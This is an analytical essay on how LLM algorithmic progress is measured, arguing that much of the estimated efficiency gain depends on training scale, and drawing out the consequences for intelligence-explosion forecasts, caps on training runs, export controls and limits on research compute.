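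Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold estimate by multiplying the gains from individual innovations. At the loss their small models reached, the innovations they tested together made a modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. They took three more estimates from other papers, which were 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better data and 1.6× for tokenizers. The product of all four figures is about 76, which leaves a 290-fold gap.

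They close most of this gap with two changes whose benefit grows with compute. The table gives their estimates for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the amount they use for 2023.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

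The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the gain. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930×, about twice as high. The 3,360× total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, tokenizers and many small innovations could explain the rest. The gap could also come from errors in the scaling exponents, to which their total is very sensitive. Ho and colleagues also count from 2014, while Gundlach and colleagues count from 2012.

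At small scale, by contrast, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law, the doubling of hardware efficiency every two years, would bring in the same time.

The decomposition attributes the whole factor of 352 to algorithms. But the corresponding estimate for 2017 levels of compute was about 77, so most of the increase came from using the transformer with more compute. The decomposition also compares the transformer with an LSTM run that developers probably could not have done.

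On the fitted lines, an LSTM with 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, like Google's published translation system, matches a transformer with about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Moving from that LSTM to a transformer with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would therefore increase effective compute about 9,500-fold. Switching to the transformer without adding compute would account for a factor of about 100. Giving the LSTM 93 times as much compute instead would account for a factor of about 26 if it could use all of it, and 1 if it had already reached its ceiling.

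| Assumption about the LSTM | Shapley credit to compute | Shapley credit to the transformer | Compute's share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can use 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | about 50× | about 190× | 42% |
| Stops improving at 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | about 10× | about 980× | 25% |

These numbers are at least as uncertain as the extrapolated lines. Even so, the same data and method give compute very different shares of the credit depending on where the LSTM's ceiling was, which nobody has measured.

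### The rebalancing of 2022

The second scale-dependent change corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice to use most of any extra compute to make the model larger. Gundlach and colleagues express this advice as

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute.

For GPT-3's 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, these formulas give about 520 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 52 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. A model trained according to the older formulas is large enough to learn far more than it can from so little text.

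In large runs, the efficiency gain from following the newer rule grows roughly as C^0.51, or about 3.2-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. The loss still falls as compute grows under the older rule, but more slowly, so the correction makes compute go further, by a factor that grows with scale, rather than making more compute usable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that researchers found the mistake so late because it hardly mattered until training runs became very large, and because the experiments needed to find it were expensive.

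The size of the correction depends on what developers would otherwise have done. At GPT-3's compute, Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives about an 11-fold gain for a developer who had followed the older advice exactly. But GPT-3 had only about a third of the parameters that the advice called for and trained on three times as much text. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a model with the best split between parameters and text would match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute, so the gain over what OpenAI did was about 3-fold. Ho and colleagues estimated a 1.75-fold gain for models the size of GPT-2 and a 4-fold gain for models the size of PaLM.

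### Better than what?

Gundlach and colleagues also showed that the rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. They considered a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary dense transformer stays at 2×, which gives a rate of progress of zero.

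The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows in proportion to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.39. If developers use 3.5 times as much compute each year, the advantage grows by a factor of about 1.63 (3.5^0.39) each year, even without any new ideas.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects that the usual method counts a single innovation repeatedly. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and change nothing else until 2025, and the transformer's advantage grows tenfold because they scale up. The usual method records tenfold algorithmic progress, or about 39% a year, in a period when the algorithms did not improve. Multiplying this by the growth in physical compute gives an accurate estimate of the compute an LSTM would have needed to match the transformer. But it credits algorithms with a gain that occurred only because developers bought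 more compute.

The zero rate is also incomplete, because it is measured against dense transformers and so leaves out the gain from switching from LSTMs, which later models depend on. Researchers need the comparison with LSTMs to measure how far the field has advanced, and the comparison with dense transformers to tell whether current methods are improving.

Statistical methods can hide this choice. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that fitting a scaling law to many models effectively averages over different performance targets to get a single rate. This method also assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. A single average rate cannot represent an innovation that has no effect at easy targets and an undefined effect at hard ones.

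Newer data has not settled how much the rate of progress varies with scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and for ones that did better with similar compute. The second comparison gave improvements of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the paper's capability scale, but there were too few starting models at different scales to test whether progress depends on compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that these estimates depend on doubtful statistical assumptions.

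### Who uses the better methods?

Another weakness of estimates from published models is that developers do not choose their methods and compute independently. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) worked out the direction of the resulting bias.

In the approach Ho and colleagues used, the growth rate of effective data is

rate = β_year / β,

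where β_year measures how much the loss falls each year with a fixed amount of text, and β how much it falls with more text. Suppose that in any given year, researchers with small budgets use the cleverest methods and researchers with large budgets use simpler ones. The large models will then seem only slightly better than the small ones, so the statistician underestimates β. Dividing by a number that is too small makes progress look too fast. If the researchers with the largest budgets also have the best methods, the error goes the other way and progress looks too slow.

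Enabling contributions should produce the second pattern, because the developers who have them are the ones who can train the largest models, but Whitfill's evidence supports the first. Ho and colleagues estimated β at about 0.04, while experiments that hold the method fixed, and so avoid the bias, give much steeper slopes. Whitfill's first estimate is that algorithmic progress is overstated by a factor of about nine.

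That factor applies to the yearly rate, so its effect on the total is very large. Ho and colleagues' central values are 0.036 for β_year and 0.040 for β, which imply that effective data grows about 2.5-fold a year. At a ninth of that exponential rate, it would grow only about 10% a year.

Selection may not explain the whole difference. Ho and colleagues suggested that their slopes could be shallow because about 80% of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws look much alike. Whitfill's correction is therefore stronger evidence that the published rate could be far too high than that it is nine times too high.

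### Did the innovations cause the spending?

All of these methods assume developers would have bought the same compute anyway. But a developer who knows that an algorithm stops improving at 10¹⁸ FLOP has no reason to pay for 10²⁰. If an innovation raises that limit and the developer responds by spending 100 times as much on compute, the innovation deserves some credit for the spending too.

By Hernandez and Brown's figures, compute grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Six years of Moore's law would explain a factor of about 8, leaving a factor of nearly 40,000 for their combined category of spending and parallelisation. They did not estimate how much of that factor came from each.

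The two kinds of innovation can affect spending in opposite ways. Suppose that a developer pays a fixed price per FLOP, values every reduction in loss equally and has a scaling exponent α. The best budget is then proportional to

m^(−α/(1+α)),

where m is the efficiency multiplier. With an exponent of 0.1, a 3× multiplier reduces the best budget by about 10%, because each further FLOP is worth slightly less to a developer who already has more effective compute. An innovation that raises the ceiling increases the budget of every developer whom the ceiling was holding back. A multiplier can also increase spending if lower losses make much more valuable products possible, which is what many developers expect.

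The timing gives some support to the idea that innovations drove spending. Ho and colleagues describe a sharp rise in compute around 2018 and 2019, soon after the transformer appeared, and link it to the emphasis on scaling since GPT-2, which was a transformer. But much of the growth OpenAI measured up to 2018 came from image recognition and game-playing systems, so the transformer cannot explain all of the growth in compute. Residual connections, larger batches and faster links between chips may have had a similar effect earlier.

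Spending also led to innovations. Hernandez and Brown report that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they think it likely that rising investment helped keep algorithmic progress going. Engineers solved the problems of large clusters because companies had bought large clusters. Chips were also getting cheaper and investors' expectations were rising, so crediting the innovations with all the growth in spending would overstate their role. The usual calculation attributes none of that growth to them.

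## What does the distinction change in forecasts and policy?

Many forecasts assume that training will keep getting more efficient at its past rate, often estimated at about threefold a year, regardless of the amount of compute. If part of that gain came from training ever larger models, the rate should fall when training runs stop growing. That would change the expected effects of automated AI research, legal limits on training runs and export controls on chips.

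### Automated research on a fixed amount of compute

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research, improve the software that trains them, and so become better or more numerous researchers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models this loop with compute held constant. Progress in the model depends on the labour of AI researchers and a fixed amount of compute for experiments.

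The outcome depends mainly on r, the returns to research. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the efficiency of training by 2^r. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that their output is proportional to the efficiency of the software. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last and progress accelerates. If r is 0.6, each takes 59% longer and the loop fizzles out.

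Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort. But if half of that efficiency growth came from larger training runs, research effort produced only the other half, and r at constant training compute is half the estimate. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes this point and concludes that the effect could very plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion. The paper's figure of one half is a supposition.

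Anson Ho, who led the work behind the 22,000-fold estimate, reaches a similar view in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI. He knows of no model of the explosion that treats growing training compute as a source of software progress. He also points to an error in the other direction, which is that published estimates of r assume efficiency grows threefold a year. He now thinks the rate is nearer tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and expects this to raise r several-fold. On a logarithmic scale, tenfold a year is 2.1 times as fast as threefold, so by the definition above r should only about double, and a halving for scale dependence would nearly cancel that increase. Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but he still gives about a 15% chance to something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

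Josephson argued in 2025 that the speed of such a takeoff depends on how easily AI systems can find compute-dependent advances, which are rare and hard to verify. One of Tom Davidson's objections was that if experiments at the largest scale were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed as fewer developers became able to run them, but it has not.

There are two better replies to the argument as a whole. The first is that researchers may have missed innovations that work at present scales. Ho doubts that many large ones remain, since people have been looking hard, but he concedes that a very large number of very capable AI researchers might find them. The second is that the compute limit is less strict than it sounds. A developer with a fixed set of chips can train for a year instead of 90 days, which allows a run four times as large, although it can do this only once.

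The second reply, which I find harder to dismiss, concerns data.

Better training text and practice tasks may save as much compute at today's scale as at a larger one. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Patel and Han's experiment with small models also supports this view, since better data saved more compute than better recipes.

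But data may get harder to improve. Forethought argues that developers have so far raised quality mostly by extracting what people already know, such as by filtering web text or paying experts to write out solutions. Once AI systems do better research than people, they will have to create data better than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it, and would be surprised if data problems made it take more than twice as long.

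### How long would a cap on training runs hold?

Some policy proposals would prohibit training runs above a certain size. One draft international agreement sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what Kimi K2 used. The draft notes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which would steadily weaken the limit. It therefore also proposes restricting AI research, a step it calls controversial.

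Forethought argues in its notes on scale-dependent algorithms that a cap on the size of training runs would hold up better than it might seem. Developers under a cap get only the algorithmic gains available at the permitted size. A method that stops larger runs from diverging doesn't help them, and a throughput gain makes the permitted run cheaper without improving the model.

Forethought used an early version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues to quantify the difference. With compute growing as it did historically, that version projected a 21,400-fold gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2025, a doubling every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the projected gain was 155-fold, a doubling every 13 months.

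The doubling times are less certain than the ratio between them. Ho converted a gain of about 20,000-fold, from an early version of the paper, to 2.23-fold a year, which implies a period of about 12 years and a doubling time of about 10 months. Gundlach and colleagues have since cut their total to 3,360-fold for 2012 to 2023, or a doubling every 11 months. Their fitted exponents imply a gain of roughly 100-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP over the same period, or a doubling every 20 months, so progress at fixed compute is still a little over half as fast as overall progress.

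The table shows how long it would take before a run at the 10²⁴ cap could match larger runs that use methods from when the cap began.

| Basis for the estimate | Doubling time | Years to match 10²⁵ FLOP | Years to match 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, growing compute | 7 months | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Forethought, fixed compute | 13 months | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Revised paper, growing compute | 11 months | 3.0 | 6.1 |
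| Revised paper, fixed compute | 20 months | 5.5 | 11.1 |

Even the fixed-compute rows may overstate how fast future architectures will improve, because nearly all of the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP comes from the switch to the transformer, which every developer has already made. The revised paper's scale-independent gain of 2.6-fold from 2017 to 2023 is a doubling about every four years.

Other evidence suggests that a cap would weaken faster. Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, roughly a third of the proposed cap, but the newer model does much better on MMLU. He calculates a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. This is one comparison on one benchmark, and GPT-3 was an inefficient starting point. But unlike the extrapolations from tiny LSTMs, it measures progress at fixed compute and near the scale of the cap.

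Part of that gain may come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with about 3% of its training compute. Under a cap, developers could distill models trained before the cap, which would help them catch up with those models but not surpass them.

A cap on training also leaves developers free to use more compute when they run a model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Developers produce these models largely by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Forethought thinks this technique probably depends on scale too, since a model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reinforce its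 successes. It acknowledges that the evidence is only suggestive.

Scale dependence also makes past progress a less reliable guide to future progress. Forethought describes a separate pool of possible innovations at each level of compute, which researchers can explore only once they can do training runs of that size. A newly opened pool might hold far more than the earlier ones did. An intelligence explosion that began after training runs had reached 10³² FLOP could then produce many algorithms that are useless at 10²⁷. The level of a cap on training runs therefore matters, because researchers have been exploring methods for runs of 10²⁴ FLOP for several years and have had much less time with larger ones.

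### More compute with frozen algorithms

The opposite policy lets training runs grow but slows algorithmic progress. Forethought's example is *AI 2040*, a proposal in which the largest runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Forethought expects this policy to work less well than its supporters hope, because scale-dependent innovations become easier to notice as compute grows. For example, if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100.

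The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the transformer's compute to the power 0.39, which suggests how large the effect could be. If a new method's advantage over today's transformers grew at the same rate, and it only matched them at 10²⁶ FLOP, then training it with 10³² FLOP would be equivalent to training a transformer with about 200 times as much compute. The late discovery of the Chinchilla correction also fits Forethought's argument.

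Even if an innovation's gains are obvious at large scale, someone has to test it at that scale to see them. A government that already supervises every run above 10²⁶ FLOP could also control which methods developers test in those runs. Supervising experiments on a few chips would be much harder, but gains that depend on scale are hardest to see in those experiments.

Freezing algorithms could also stop compute from growing. Marin could not take its 8-billion-parameter recipe to 32 billion parameters without adding query-key normalization, and a millionfold increase in compute would probably cause many similar problems. To avoid this, regulators would have to permit the methods that keep large runs working and forbid the ones that make compute go further, but many methods do both.

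### Who gains from methods that pay only at scale?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained more from algorithms than small ones. They estimate that developers at the compute frontier gained a factor of tens of thousands, well above the paper's revised total, while small developers' gains were close to the pace of hardware improvement.

The fitted exponents imply that if one developer has 1% of another's compute, its reducible loss is 1.36 times as high when both use LSTMs and 1.53 times as high when both use transformers. Switching from LSTMs to transformers gives both developers better models but widens the gap between them.

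That seems to favour export controls, which limit a country's access to advanced chips. Sanderson and colleagues think such controls would slow progress but could not prevent all of it, because some methods help at any scale. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performs similarly or worse, took 30.8 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures, and the comparison also reflects differences in chips, data and architecture.

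Josephson also argues that the most important methods DeepSeek used, such as mixture of experts, work best at scale, so a developer with still fewer chips would have gained less from them. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

It is less clear whether controls would also slow a country's research. Josephson expects them to hinder the discovery and testing of the largest advances. Barnett thinks that rival states already have enough hardware for current algorithmic research. A critic of Josephson's essay takes a middle position, guessing that a fivefold cut in compute would slow algorithmic research by a factor of about 2, or 3.5 if AI systems did the research. These positions are partly about different questions, because a country can invent a method on a few chips and still lack the compute to benefit from it.

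The concern with dangerous capabilities is that they spread. Epoch AI gives the example of a model good enough to help novices develop bioweapons. If the compute needed to train such a model falls several-fold a year, novices could soon train one themselves. Scale-dependent gains do not lower that requirement once everyone uses the same architecture, so novices would be able to train one later than the usual rate implies. Better data and distillation do lower the requirement, and novices need no training run if a developer publishes its model's parameters.

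### Caps on research compute

Governments could also limit the compute that researchers use for experiments. Barnett considers two such limits in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. A FLOP cap restricts the number of operations, for example to 10²¹ a month, and a hardware cap restricts how many chips a researcher may use. A FLOP cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out the original experiments for only about half of the 36 innovations he catalogued, and so would a hardware cap of eight H100 chips.

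The table applies two caps. The first is 10²¹ FLOP, which by his figures would have allowed 18 of the 36. The second is eight H100s, or about 8,000 trillion operations per second.

| Innovation | FLOP used | Hardware (trillion operations per second) | Under 10²¹ FLOP? | Under eight H100s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 | yes | yes |
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 | yes | yes |
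| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | yes | yes |
| ZeRO memory sharding | negligible | 50,000 | yes | no |
| Tensor parallelism | 7.0 × 10²² | 64,000 | no | no |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 1.1 × 10²³ | not known | no | not known |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 1.2 × 10²³ | not known | no | not known |

Of the catalogue's nine techniques for spreading a training run over many chips, seven fit under the FLOP cap, but seven exceed the hardware cap. A hardware cap therefore mainly restricts innovations that make more compute usable, while a FLOP cap restricts scaling studies and architectures that researchers tested in large models.

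The hardware result covers only the 23 innovations for which Barnett could estimate the hardware. Both results give each innovation the same weight, so the transformer counts the same as a small change to the tokenizer. An idea that passes the test might still not have proved itself, because the figures cover only the first paper on each innovation and leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that showed it held up in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute would hinder both the discovery and the use of scale-dependent methods.

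Other omissions make the caps look stricter than they would be. Researchers short of compute could run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. Tensor parallelism exceeds the FLOP cap because its paper trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model, but checking that the method worked did not require a model that large.

Caps on compute may constrain research more in future. Among innovations with measurable compute, the FLOP used in experiments has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might therefore slow research, even though they are 10 to 100 times below what the largest training runs used in 2025. He expects researchers under a strict cap to turn to innovations that take little compute to develop and that help most in models trained with little compute.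 Those innovations would also do the most to weaken a cap on training runs.
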